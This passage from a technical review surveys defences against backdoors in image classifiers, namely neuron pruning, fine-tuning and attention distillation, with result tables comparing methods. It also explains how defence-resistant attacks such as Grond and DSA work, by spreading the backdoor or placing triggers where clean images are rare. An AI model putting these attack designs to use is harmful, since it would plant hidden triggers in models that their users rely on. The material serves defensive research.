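With 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, RNP reduced average attack success over 12 attacks from 96.3% to 5.0%, compared with 14.3% for ANP and 56.5% for fine-pruning. Clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.2%. Removing 41 neurons was enough to remove the BadNets backdoor. RNP and ANP differed most on feature collision (FC), an attack that crafts poisoned images whose features inside the network resemble those of clean images. Attack success on FC was 1.8% after RNP and 74.8% after ANP. ANP did better against the Input-Aware attack, reducing attack success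 to 9.2%, compared with 15.2% for RNP.

### Filter size and inverse masks

Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, look at the size of a filter's weights. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights the network does not need, so a large filter should be an important one. A filter that also carries a backdoor has extra weights for the trigger, and is larger than its usefulness on clean images would explain. Their method, MNP, looks for such filters by minimising

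L(m ⊙ w) + λ Σⱼ mⱼ‖wⱼ‖

over the masks m, where wⱼ is the j-th filter, ‖wⱼ‖ its size and λ the strength of the penalty. Large filters are expensive to keep, so their masks fall unless clean images need them.

This step alone was enough against BadNets and WaNet. Some newer attacks leave smaller backdoor filters, which are hard to tell from useless ones, so MNP first unlearns the clean task much as RNP does. It also computes a second set of masks on the original network, raising each one as far as the clean loss allows, to mark the filters the clean task depends on. It then adds the two sets and prunes the filters with the lowest totals, 30 per model in the experiments.

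Li, Jiang and Yi compared five pruning methods on CIFAR-10. The averages below separate seven widely used attacks from three harder ones: FC, DFST (whose trigger is a change of visual style) and LIRA (which trains the trigger and the network together).

| Method | Attack success, seven common attacks | Attack success, three harder attacks | Clean accuracy, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.5% | 99.3% | 92.9% |
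| Fine-pruning | 47.6% | 89.8% | 84.4% |
| ANP | 3.5% | 39.5% | 89.9% |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | 4.1% | 61.8% | 88.5% |
| RNP | 1.7% | 15.3% | 91.1% |
| MNP | 1.2% | 10.7% | 92.2% |

All four sensitivity- or size-based methods worked far better than fine-pruning against the common attacks. Their results differed more on the harder attacks, and even MNP left DFST with a success rate of 20.4%. Results also vary between laboratories. RNP reduced DFST's success rate to 4.6% in its own paper, but only to 25.7% in this comparison.

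Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, try to identify backdoor channels by keeping them and removing the clean ones. Each channel gets a mask value a and a selection value s, both between 0 and 1. If g is a steep function that is close to 0 for negative numbers and close to 1 for positive ones, the mask and its inverse are

mask = g(a − ½) + s·g(½ − a)

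inverse = g(½ − a) + s·g(a − ½)

When s is near 1, both versions keep the channel, so the normal task and the backdoor can share it. When s is near 0, only one version keeps it.

The method first sets the masks so that the inverse mask removes channels the clean task needs. It then searches for a change to each clean image that alters the full network's prediction and produces the same new prediction under the inverse mask. Such a change has to work through the channels that the inverse mask keeps, so it stands in for the unknown trigger. The method then adjusts the masks until the pruned network classifies the altered images as the original network classified the unaltered ones, and repeats the process.

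Dunnett and colleagues write that fine-tuning has generally beaten pruning, but degrades more when clean data is scarce. They report that their method outperforms earlier pruning methods and is competitive with the best fine-tuning ones. It is particularly good at restoring the correct labels of triggered images.

### Pruning thresholds do not always transfer

All these methods produce a score for each neuron, and the defender still has to choose where to cut. A small error can be costly, as Li, Lyu and colleagues found when they varied RNP's threshold on a BadNets model with 93.4% clean accuracy:

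| Mask threshold | Neurons removed | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 11 | 95.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.65 | 23 | 81% | 92.8% |
| 0.70 | 41 | 0.2% | 92.2% |
| 0.75 | 75 | 0% | 91.2% |
| 0.80 | 178 | 0% | 86.9% |

The defender can see only the last column, which hardly changes between 0.65 and 0.70 even though the backdoor disappears. The paper's usual rule is to prune until clean accuracy has dropped by about two points, which here would mean stopping at 0.70. A defender willing to lose only one point would stop at 0.65 and leave in place a backdoor that works 81% of the time.

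The right setting also depends on the network. Channel Lipschitz pruning worked best with u at about 9 on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, but that value failed on other designs. Zheng and colleagues recommend 3 to 4 for general use. Wu and Wang found that pruning a fixed share of neurons doesn't transfer well between networks. They had to prune 5% of neurons to remove the backdoor from a ResNet-18, but pruning more than 5% badly damaged MobileNet-V2, a smaller network. Mask thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5 worked on all four designs they tested, although MobileNet-V2 also needed a lower ε.

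In tests by Li, Lyu and colleagues, no such adjustment made ANP or RNP work well on EfficientNet-B0, another compact network. Removing a BadNets backdoor lowered clean accuracy from 76.7% to 34.3% with ANP and to 65.6% with RNP. The researchers suggest that small networks have too few neurons to separate the backdoor from the normal task.

Wu and Wang propose that the defender plant a known backdoor in another model, find settings that remove it, and use the same settings on the suspect model. In their tests, the best values of α were similar for BadNets, Blended and LC. This is a sensible way to choose settings, but it assumes the unknown backdoor resembles the planted one.

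Published results can overstate what a defender would achieve. Xu and colleagues first found that fine-pruning the last convolutional layer reduced attack success to 5% or less in 18 of 32 runs. After they corrected their experiments to model a realistic defender, it did so in none of 32 runs, at any level of pruning they tried.

### Backdoors spread over many neurons

An outlier rule works only if backdoor channels are rare. In the 20-channel example, suppose that three channels, rather than one, have the value 4.2, and seven have 1.2. The mean rises to 1.55 and the standard deviation to 1.12, so with u = 3 the cut-off is 4.90 and the defender removes nothing. At most 1/(1 + u²) of any set of numbers can lie u or more standard deviations above the mean, so with u = 3 the rule can never remove more than a tenth of a layer's channels.

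ANP and RNP don't have this limit, but they also have to remove more neurons for more elaborate attacks. RNP removed 28 for Blended, 112 for LIRA and 155 for FC. Li, Lyu and colleagues still consider these numbers small and conclude that only a few neurons are responsible for a backdoor.

Xu, Liu and colleagues examined 12 common attacks and found that all of them left prominent backdoor neurons, including attacks designed to hide the trigger in the image or its effects inside the network. Grond, an attack introduced in the same paper, prevents this by pruning channels with suspiciously high Lipschitz values during training, which forces the backdoor to spread through the network. It outperformed all 12 attacks against four pruning defences, including ANP, RNP and channel Lipschitz pruning. Adding the same pruning step to other attacks made most of them harder to remove.

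Grond requires control of the training process, so a victim who trains their own model on poisoned data is safe from it. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, describe an attack that requires control of only the training data. It gives each image its own faint trigger and moves the triggered images into regions where clean images are rare. The neuron-pruning defence they tested found nothing to remove at any threshold.

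### Sensitive neurons that clean images also need

A neuron can be sensitive without being involved in a backdoor. Wu and Wang acknowledge that clean networks also make errors when their neurons are changed adversarially. A more thorough search for these changes can make ANP less effective. Against the Blended attack with ε = 0.4, ANP with a one-step search removed 233 neurons and reduced attack success to 0.5%. With ten steps, it removed 296 neurons, but attack success was still 31.3%. Wu and Wang explain that the stronger search makes so many neurons sensitive that sensitivity no longer distinguishes the ones that carry the backdoor.

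Other neurons serve both the backdoor and the normal task. Li, Jiang and Yi removed filters one at a time and measured the loss on clean and on triggered images. Removing some filters raised both losses, so pruning them weakens the normal task as well as the backdoor. The clean-label attacks on spiking networks in *Temporal Poisoning* survived pruning for a similar reason.

The overlap seems to grow when the attacker poisons fewer images. Most of the tests above poison 8% to 10% of the training data. Li, Lyu and colleagues lowered this to 1%, or 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, which is still far more than the roughly 50 that were enough for the 2017 face-recognition attack. With 500 poisoned images, ANP left attack success at 75.8% and clean accuracy at only 59.4%. RNP did better, with 5.3% attack success and 84.8% clean accuracy, but its clean accuracy fell to 56.3% with 250 poisoned images.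 More clean data did not reliably help RNP. When the clean set grew to 5,000 images, the accuracy of models with Input-Aware and LC backdoors dropped from nearly 90% to below 30%, perhaps because more unlearning led RNP to prune clean neurons.

MNP's extra masks and the shared channels of Dunnett and colleagues both address this problem. With 250 poisoned images, MNP kept 85.8% clean accuracy, far more than RNP, but it left 10.4% attack success where RNP left none. MNP was much less effective when the same number of images was used to train the network to shift every class to the next one, reducing attack success only from 63.5% to 44.4%.

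Pruning may not remove a backdoor even with better information about which neurons respond to the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues estimated the trigger-activated change without knowing the trigger, and used the estimate to choose which neurons to prune. After pruning, a Trojan attack, in which the attacker optimises the trigger to excite chosen neurons, still succeeded 69.9% of the time on CIFAR-10, and the Blended attack succeeded 56.1% of the time on GTSRB. Fine-tuning the pruned networks preserved their accuracy but often restored the backdoor. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, attack success rose to 100%. The researchers got better results by using the same estimate to guide fine-tuning, without removing any neurons.

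## Fine-tuning on clean data as a way to make the model forget

Fine-tuning keeps every neuron and continues training the network on the clean set. In the running example, the defender has a few thousand correctly labelled photographs, none with a white square in the corner. The loss measures only how well the network labels these photographs, so it does not penalise the network for labelling a frog with a white square as an airplane.

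Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, write down what a defender would ideally minimise:

E[ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ] − E[ ℓ(f_θ(x + Δ), ŷ) ]

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, ℓ is the loss on one image, y is the correct label, Δ is the trigger, ŷ is the target class, and E is the average over the clean set. The first term is the clean loss. The second is the backdoor loss, which is low when the network assigns triggered images to the target class, so subtracting it favors networks in which the backdoor fails. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can calculate only the clean loss, so any effect of fine-tuning on the backdoor is a side effect.

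There are three plausible explanations of this side effect:

- The normal task and the backdoor share many weights. Training on clean images moves these weights, and no poisoned image pulls them back.
- A high learning rate, which makes each training step large, throws the network out of the region of weights where the backdoor works. It then settles somewhere else.
- Training programs usually crop, shift and flip images at random, which is called augmentation. Some of these changes may resemble a trigger, and since the altered images keep their correct labels, the network may learn to ignore it.

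Plain fine-tuning works against some attacks and hardly at all against others. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, and Wei and colleagues both tested it on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network, 10% poisoning and a clean set equal to 5% of the training data. The LF attack uses a trigger that leaves no obvious mark in the image's frequency spectrum.

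| Attack | Success after fine-tuning, Zhu and colleagues | Success after fine-tuning, Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| SIG | 5.7% | 2.4% |
| WaNet | 1.3% | 17.1% |
| Input-Aware | 65.9% | 1.7% |
| SSBA | 90.0% | 74.8% |
| Blended | 82.2% | 96.1% |
| LF | 93.9% | 78.4% |

Fine-tuning removed BadNets and SIG in both studies, but not SSBA, Blended or LF. The two studies' results for Input-Aware differ by 64 points, so a single successful repair is weak evidence that fine-tuning generally removes a given attack.

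### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

After Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the network with the Blended backdoor for 100 passes through the clean set, the size of each neuron's weights in the last convolutional layer had hardly changed. The gradients were very small even in the first batch, because the network already labelled clean images well and there was little error to correct. The gradients were also no larger for the neurons that reacted most to the trigger. The problem is most extreme for dormant neurons, which get almost no gradient from clean images.

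A backdoor that shares weights with the normal task therefore survives fine-tuning unless those weights change, and training on a new task can change them. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) tested a backdoored encoder, a network that turns images into features for other people's classifiers. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time when the user trained only a new classifier on top of the encoder, but 12.7% of the time after the user fine-tuned the whole network on the new task for one pass through the data. A new task produces more errors, and so larger weight changes, than one the network has already learned, which may explain the difference.

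Wei and colleagues measured the effect of distance directly. They fine-tuned four backdoored networks on all the clean data available, so that a shortage of data could not explain a failure, and then examined points on the straight line

θ_t = θ_init + t(θ_ft − θ_init)

where θ_init are the backdoored weights and θ_ft the fine-tuned ones. Between t = 0 and t = 1, the clean loss fell, but for most attacks the backdoor loss stayed low. Only BadNets was an exception. When the researchers went somewhat beyond t = 1 in the same direction, the backdoor loss rose sharply and attack success fell, with little effect on the clean loss. Fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but had stopped too early.

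They explain this with an approximation. Suppose the backdoored weights are at a minimum of the backdoor loss L_bd, so that its slope there is zero. Then

L_bd(θ_t) − L_bd(θ_init) ≈ (t²/2) · dᵀHd

where d = θ_ft − θ_init and H is the matrix of second derivatives of L_bd, which describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. Doubling the distance quadruples the increase. If moving to the fine-tuned weights raises the backdoor loss by 0.1, moving twice as far raises it by about 0.4. At a minimum, dᵀHd cannot be negative, but it can be close to zero if the backdoor loss is flat in the direction of d. Distance alone therefore guarantees nothing, and an attacker can try to make the region around the backdoored weights flat.

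### Large learning rates and super-fine-tuning

The simplest way to move the weights further is to raise the learning rate. In tests by Sha and colleagues, a rate of 0.0001 left attack success high after 100 passes through the data. A rate of 0.001 removed the backdoor gradually over 100 passes, and a rate of 0.1 removed it within one. The highest rates also lowered clean accuracy, the same trade-off that Wu and Wang had found.

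Super-fine-tuning, the method that Sha and colleagues propose, alternates between large and small steps:

1. Raise the learning rate steadily from 0.0003 to 0.1, then bring it back down.
2. Repeat this cycle for about ten passes through the data.
3. Continue with smaller cycles that peak at 0.001.

The high learning rates in super-fine-tuning are meant to remove the backdoor, and the low ones to restore clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the Blended attack still succeeded 97.8% of the time after 100 passes of ordinary fine-tuning. Super-fine-tuning reduced that to about 8% and kept clean accuracy at 93.7%.

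These results come from fine-tuning on a clean copy of the entire training set, which few defenders have. With 20% of it, super-fine-tuning still reduced the Blended attack's success rate to 4.4%, but with 10%, or 5,000 images, the rate was still 95.4%. Raising the peak learning rate to 0.3 removed almost all the backdoors at this size, but it lowered the Blended model's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%. Large steps reduce accuracy more when the clean set is smaller, so later methods try to control the direction in which the weights move instead of only moving them further.

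### FT-SAM and flat minima

Zhu and colleagues start from the observation that neurons with large weights tend to react strongly to the trigger. Their method, FT-SAM, uses sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a general training technique that looks for a flat minimum, where the loss stays low even if the weights change a little. It solves

min over w of { max over ε of L(w + ε) }, subject to ‖T_w⁻¹ε‖₂ ≤ ρ

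where w are the weights, ε is a change to them, L is the loss on the clean set and ρ limits the size of the change. T_w is a diagonal matrix of the absolute values of the weights, and it allows larger weights to change more. For each batch of clean images, FT-SAM takes two steps:

1. Calculate the most harmful change, which is approximately ε = ρ · T_w²∇L(w) / ‖T_w∇L(w)‖₂.
2. Calculate the gradient at w + ε, and use it to update the original weights w.

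Because T_w is squared in step 1, a weight of 1.0 changes 100 times as much as a weight of 0.1 with the same gradient. This harmful change causes errors for the network to correct, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks. Most of these errors come from the neurons with the largest weights. The weights of those neurons shrank the most in the experiments. ANP uses a similar search to choose which neurons to remove, whereas FT-SAM keeps them all.

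With 5% of CIFAR-10 as the clean set, the average success rate of ten attacks was 38.8% after plain fine-tuning and 2.5% after FT-SAM. Clean accuracy was about 92% with both. With only 500 clean images, FT-SAM still kept every attack's success rate below 5%. On Tiny ImageNet, it reduced average attack success to 1.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 56.4% to 52.2%.

FT-SAM can also replace the fine-tuning that often follows pruning. After ANP, the LF attack succeeded 26.4% of the time. Plain fine-tuning of the pruned network raised this to 63.3%, while FT-SAM lowered it to 4.0%.

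Two related methods, I-BAU and SAU, use adversarial unlearning, which means they search for trigger-like changes to the images and train the network to resist them. I-BAU looks for one change that causes errors on many images, while SAU looks for changes that fool both the original and the repaired network. Unlike these two, the fine-tuning methods in this section never construct a substitute for the trigger.

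### Why low poisoning rates make fine-tuning fail

In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) found that backdoors were harder to remove when the attacker had poisoned fewer images. They planted four backdoors in CIFAR-10 networks at poisoning rates between 0.5% and 20%, then tried to remove them using 2% of the training data. At rates of 10% or more, fine-tuning worked well, as did training only the last layer (the classifier), which reduced every attack's success rate to below 5%. At lower rates, both methods generally failed.

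The researchers then compared several ways of fine-tuning at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%. These are averages over the four attacks, BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LC:

| What the defender trains | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| Classifier only | 90.9% | 94.4% |
| Whole network | 74.4% | 92.6% |
| Whole network, with the classifier reset to random weights (FT-init) | 52.6% | 93.6% |
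| Everything except the classifier, which is reset and then frozen (FE-tuning) | 15.1% | 91.8% |

Min and colleagues attribute this to where triggered images lie in the network's feature space. They plotted the features of two networks with a Blended backdoor. Triggered images formed their own cluster in the network trained with 10% poisoning, but were mixed with ordinary images of the target class in the one trained with 1%. In the running example, a frog with a white square would have nearly the same features as a real airplane at the lower rate. Changing only the classifier could not separate the two without also mislabelling airplanes, so the earlier layers have to change.

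Such plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two and can distort distances, so they are weak evidence alone. The table is better evidence for the explanation. Training only the classifier had no effect, while methods that forced the features to change did much better, and FE-tuning, which forces the largest change, did best.

Fine-tuning can also fail for reasons other than mixed features. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues, the Blended attack survived fine-tuning at a poisoning rate of 10%, where its features should be separate. The learning rate, how the attacker trained the network and the design of the trigger may all contribute.

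The effect of the poisoning rate is also evidence against augmentation as the main explanation. A BadNets patch looks the same whether the attacker stamps it on 10% of the images or 1%, so random cropping resembles it equally closely in both cases. Yet fine-tuning removed the backdoor at 10%, while at 1% the attack still succeeded 99.8% of the time. The strong effect of the learning rate also suggests that augmentation is not the main explanation. None of these experiments isolates augmentation, so it may still make a smaller contribution.

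### Feature shift tuning

FE-tuning removes most backdoors but costs almost three points of clean accuracy, because the frozen classifier is random. Feature shift tuning (FST) lets the classifier learn but keeps it away from its old weights. It solves

min over θ, w of { E[ L(f(w; φ(θ; x)), y) ] + α⟨w, w_ori⟩ }, subject to ‖w‖₂ = C

The symbols have these meanings:

- x and y are a clean image and its correct label, and E is the average over the clean set.
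- φ(θ; x) are the features that the earlier layers, with weights θ, extract from x.
- f is the classifier and w its weights, which start from random values.
- w_ori are the classifier weights of the backdoored model.
- L is the usual classification loss.
- ⟨w, w_ori⟩ is the inner product, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results.
- α sets the strength of the penalty. It was 0.2 for CIFAR-10.
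- C is the length of w_ori, and the constraint keeps w at that length.

With both lengths fixed at C, the inner product equals C² times the cosine of the angle between w and w_ori, so it ranges from C² when the new classifier matches the old one to −C² when they are opposite. Without the length constraint, training could lower the penalty indefinitely by making w longer in the direction opposite to w_ori. The penalty acts only on the classifier, but when the classifier changes, the earlier layers have to adjust the features to keep clean images correctly labelled. Min and colleagues use the old classifier as a stand-in for the backdoor's features, which a defender cannot observe without the trigger.

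On CIFAR-10, FST reduced average attack success from 87.8% to 0.5% across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate, with rates of at most 5%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.1%. Attack success was 11.8% after FE-tuning and 22.1% after a simplified version of FT-SAM. FST needed only ten passes through the clean set, and it kept overall attack success below 2% even with only 50 clean images.

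The test included Adaptive-Blend, an attack that deliberately mixes the features of triggered and clean images. FST reduced its success rate from 83.0% to 1.4%.

FST reduces clean accuracy more on some larger models. With a transformer on Tiny ImageNet, it fell from 85.2% to 79.7%. On VGG19-BN, a convolutional network whose classifier has more than one layer, FST failed until the researchers applied it to the whole classifier. A low attack success rate after FST doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. In the 2024 tests by Min and colleagues, attack success rose by about 85 points on average after brief training on a few poisoned examples.

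### Moving away from the compromised weights

Distance-Driven Detoxification (D3), by Wei and colleagues, makes distance from the backdoored model the goal of training and treats clean accuracy as a limit:

min over θ of { −‖θ_s − θ_init,s‖ + λ · max(0, L_cl(θ) − ε) }

Here θ_s are the weights included in the distance, θ_init,s are their values in the backdoored model, and L_cl is the clean loss. In the main experiments, θ_s are the weights of the linear layers, and D3 keeps their overall size fixed. The second term is zero as long as the clean loss is at most ε, which was set to 0.1, equivalent to giving the correct class a probability of about 90%. Above that limit, λ, which was set to 10, controls how strongly the penalty grows.

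D3 and FST are more alike than their formulas suggest. If θ_s and θ_init,s both have length C, then

‖θ_s − θ_init,s‖² = 2C² − 2⟨θ_s, θ_init,s⟩

so increasing the distance is the same as lowering the inner product that FST penalises. The main differences are that FST resets the classifier at the start, and that D3 stops trying to lower the clean loss once it is below the limit.

On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, D3 reduced the Blended attack's success rate to 0.2%, compared with 96.1% for plain fine-tuning and 11.6% for FT-SAM. After D3, the success rates of BadNets, WaNet, Input-Aware and LF were all 1.3% or less. Clean accuracy changed little across the five attacks, rising in two cases and falling by at most 1.2 points in the others. However, *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a CIFAR-100 model in which one class lost at least 24 points of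 accuracy after D3, even though overall accuracy rose.

The balance between distance and clean accuracy is also hard to set without the trigger. When Wei and colleagues raised λ, the parameter that controls this balance, from 10 to 40, clean accuracy on the Blended model rose by half a point, but attack success rose from 0.2% to 23.4%. A defender without the trigger could measure only the change in clean accuracy, and might take it for an improvement.

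Wei and colleagues also tested an attacker who uses SAM while planting the backdoor. This makes the surrounding region flat, so that moving a short distance barely affects the backdoor. Liu and colleagues had raised a similar possibility in 2018. With the strongest version of the attack, the success rates after repair were:

| Attack | Plain fine-tuning | FT-SAM | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 71.2% | 54.8% | 1.2% |
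| Blended | 82.2% | 91.9% | 2.7% |
| WaNet | 21.4% | 18.9% | 1.5% |

FT-SAM's search for a flat minimum helps little when the attacker has already put the backdoored model in one, whereas D3 keeps moving the weights even from there. However, this attacker did not design the backdoor around D3's choice of layers, and D3 might do worse against an attacker who did.

Two-Stage Backdoor Defense (TSBD), which Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduce in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, moves selected weights abruptly instead of pushing a whole layer away. The researchers made backdoored networks unlearn either clean images or triggered ones, by raising the loss on them. The same neurons tended to change most in both cases, so a defender can look for backdoor neurons using clean images alone. The method works as follows:

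1. Unlearn the clean set, much as RNP does.
2. For each neuron, add up the absolute changes in all its weights.
3. Return to the original network, select the neurons with the largest totals, and set the weights that changed most within them to zero.
4. Fine-tune the network on the clean set with a penalty on large gradients.

Step 3 removes single weights and leaves the rest of each neuron intact, because these neurons may also help with clean images. The penalty in step 4 is there because plain fine-tuning can bring the backdoor back. The new loss is

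L_ft(θ) = L(θ) + λ‖∇L(θ)‖₂

where L is the ordinary loss on clean images. Lin and colleagues approximate its gradient by mixing two ordinary gradients, one at the current weights and one a short step uphill. The uphill gradient is the one that standard SAM uses, so the second stage of TSBD is close to a milder form of SAM. The researchers tested the method with 5% of the training data against eight attacks, and report that it outperformed earlier defences.

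### A backdoor where clean images are rare

All these methods take their corrections from clean images. The Density-aware Sample-specific Attack (DSA), by Wang and colleagues, exploits this by placing triggered images where the defender has few clean ones. Let ρ be the poisoning rate, p(x) the density of clean images around x, and q(x) the density of triggered images there. If clean images around x never belong to the target class, an ideal classifier trained on the poisoned data gives that class the probability

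ρq(x) / [ (1 − ρ)p(x) + ρq(x) ]

With 1% poisoning and equal densities of triggered and clean images in a region, 1% of the training images there are poisoned, so clean images outnumber them. If triggered images are 1,000 times as dense as clean ones, the poisoned share is 10 / (0.99 + 10), or 91%. The attacker therefore needs few poisoned images in a region where clean images are rare, and the backdoor hardly affects ordinary images. Fine-tuning on clean data should also have little effect there, since few clean images produce gradients that would correct the network.

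To find such regions, the attacker trains one network to estimate the ratio of the two densities and another to generate a faint trigger for each image that changes no pixel by more than 4/255 of its range. The attacker alternates between training the two networks, because every change to the triggers also changes their density.

Wang and colleagues repaired the poisoned models with FST, using a clean dataset 2% the size of the poisoned training data. They compared DSA with six other attacks at three poisoning rates.

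| Collection | DSA success after FST, at 5% / 1% / 0.5% poisoning | Best other attack, at the same rates |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% / 96.7% / 100% | 1.5% / 0.2% / 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.8% / 79.4% / 60.2% | 13.8% / 8.6% / 5.2% |
| GTSRB | 52.2% / 40.2% / 71.3% | 0.6% / 0.4% / 0.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.8% / 43.3% / 31.5% | 6.8% / 3.1% / 1.3% |

The paper reports that DSA beats the strongest rival by 50 to 85 points, but its table shows leads of about 30 to almost 100. Resetting the classifier and fine-tuning the whole network had even less effect on CIFAR-10, where DSA's success rate stayed above 99.9% at every poisoning rate.

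Pruning did no better on CIFAR-10. With fine-pruning, the DSA attack kept working until the defender had removed nearly all of the 512 filters, by which point clean accuracy had also collapsed. RNP disabled every other attack but found almost nothing to remove from the DSA model. Wang and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is spread across the network.

How well DSA survives repair depends on the classifier the attacker uses to design the triggers. With the weakest of five classifiers, attack success fell from 99.7% before repair to 43.9% after FST. With the strongest, it was 87.1% after FST.

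These tests may not have used FST as Min and colleagues designed it. The main text describes a version with a sharpness-aware objective, while the appendix describes one that selectively updates the weights most relevant to the normal task. Neither mentions the penalty on the old classifier. The version tested was not a weak defence in general, since it removed most of the other attacks almost completely, as the original did. All three fine-tuning methods in the experiment come from Min and colleagues, so it does not show whether D3, which puts more emphasis on distance, would remove a backdoor that clean images barely reach.

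## Distillation from a purified teacher

Fine-tuning corrects a network using only the labels of clean images. Distillation also corrects the network, called the student, by training it to imitate another network, called the teacher.

Engineers mostly use distillation to make a small, cheap model that behaves like a large one. The student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to all the classes, which carry more information than a single label. A number T, the temperature, often softens them:

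pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zₖ is the teacher's score for class k. If the scores for frog, cat and airplane are 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are about 87%, 12% and 2% at T = 1, and 51%, 31% and 19% at T = 4.

A defender who had a clean network that did the same job well would use it instead of repairing the backdoored one, so the teacher usually has to be derived from the backdoored model and the clean set. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of defences, describes the aim as knowledge filtering, in which the student should learn the normal task from the teacher without learning the backdoor.

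### Neural Attention Distillation

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, introduced a method (NAD) that researchers still use as a baseline. It has three steps:

1. Copy the backdoored network and fine-tune the copy on the clean set. The copy is the teacher.
2. Freeze the teacher's weights, and take the original backdoored network as the student.
3. Train the student on the same clean images, both to give the correct labels and to match the teacher's attention maps.

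An attention map summarises where in an image a layer responds most strongly. If layer l has C channels and Fᵢˡ is the grid of activations in channel i, the map adds up the squared activations at each position:

A(Fˡ) = Σᵢ |Fᵢˡ|², for i = 1 to C

Squaring gives the strongest activations more weight. The distance between the maps of the teacher (T) and the student (S) is

L_NAD(F_Tˡ, F_Sˡ) = ‖ A(F_Tˡ)/‖A(F_Tˡ)‖₂ − A(F_Sˡ)/‖A(F_Sˡ)‖₂ ‖₂

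where ‖·‖₂ is the length of a map treated as a list of numbers. Dividing each map by its length removes differences in overall strength, so only the pattern counts. The distance is 0 for identical patterns and √2, or about 1.41, for patterns with no overlap.

Take a layer with two channels and four positions, and these invented activations for one clean photograph:

| | Upper left | Upper right | Lower left | Lower right |
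|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, channel 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Student, channel 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Student's map** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Teacher, channel 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Teacher, channel 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Teacher's map** | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The student responds mainly to the lower right corner, where the attacker puts the trigger, and the teacher mainly to the upper left. The student's and teacher's maps have lengths √104 ≈ 10.20 and √30 ≈ 5.48, respectively. Dividing each map by its length gives (0.20, 0, 0, 0.98) for the student and (0.91, 0.18, 0, 0.37) for the teacher, and the distance between these is about 0.96. Training reduces this distance by shifting the student's response away from the corner.

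The total loss is

L_total = E[ L_CE(F_S(x), y) + β · Σₗ L_NAD(F_Tˡ(x), F_Sˡ(x)) ]

where L_CE is the usual classification loss for an image x with label y, E is the average over the clean set, and β sets how much the attention maps count. The sum runs over the groups of layers whose maps the method compares.

### The original experiments

Li and colleagues tested neural attention distillation (NAD) on WRN-16-1, a small convolutional network with three groups of residual blocks, using a clean set of 5% of the training data. They tested five attacks on CIFAR-10 and one on GTSRB, Refool, whose trigger looks like a reflection in a window. They compared NAD with fine-tuning, fine-pruning and mode connectivity repair, which searches for a clean model along a path between two other models.

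| Attack | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Mode connectivity repair | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 17.2% | 99.7% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Trojan | 100% | 71.8% | 41.0% | 41.3% | 19.6% |
| Blended | 99.97% | 36.6% | 93.6% | 64.3% | 4.0% |
| LC | 99.2% | 75.1% | 29.9% | 33.0% | 9.2% |
| SIG | 99.9% | 9.2% | 74.3% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Refool | 95.2% | 14.4% | 63.5% | 8.8% | 3.2% |
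| **Average attack success** | 99.0% | 37.4% | 67.0% | 25.6% | 7.2% |
| **Average clean accuracy** | 83.5% | 80.6% | 80.5% | 79.8% | 80.8% |

NAD lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points, slightly less than the other three methods did. The comparison with fine-tuning is the most informative because both methods used the same learning rate and augmentation, so most of the gap between 37.4% and 7.2% should come from the attention maps. The comparison with fine-pruning is less informative because the network's last layer has only 64 channels, and the researchers suspect that the backdoor and the normal task share many of them.

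With 20% of the training data, NAD reduced the average attack success rate almost to zero. With 1% (500 images on CIFAR-10), the rate was still 35.9% and clean accuracy fell by 4.7 points.

The researchers also moved the BadNets trigger to the centre of the image, where most of the objects are, so that the network's attention to the trigger would look more like its attention to the object. Against the strongest version of this attack, the attack success rate was 90.8% after fine-tuning and 5.8% after neural attention distillation (NAD).

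### How a flawed teacher can produce a cleaner student

After fine-tuning alone, the LC attack still succeeded 75.1% of the time, so the teacher for that attack presumably still had a working backdoor. The attack succeeded only 9.2% of the time against the student. According to Li and colleagues, fine-tuning weakens the network's response to the trigger and strengthens the neurons that serve the normal task, even when it does not disable the backdoor. Squaring the activations amplifies this difference, and the student's own training provides a second round of cleaning.

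One argument for distilling attention maps is that each map combines all the channels, so backdoor neurons receive corrections even when clean images do not activate them. The formula supports this only in part, because the derivative of Fᵢ² is 2Fᵢ, so a fully dormant channel still gets no correction, just as in fine-tuning. A more important advantage may be that the student's and teacher's attention maps can differ even when every label is right, so distillation can continue to correct the student after plain fine-tuning has stalled for lack of errors.

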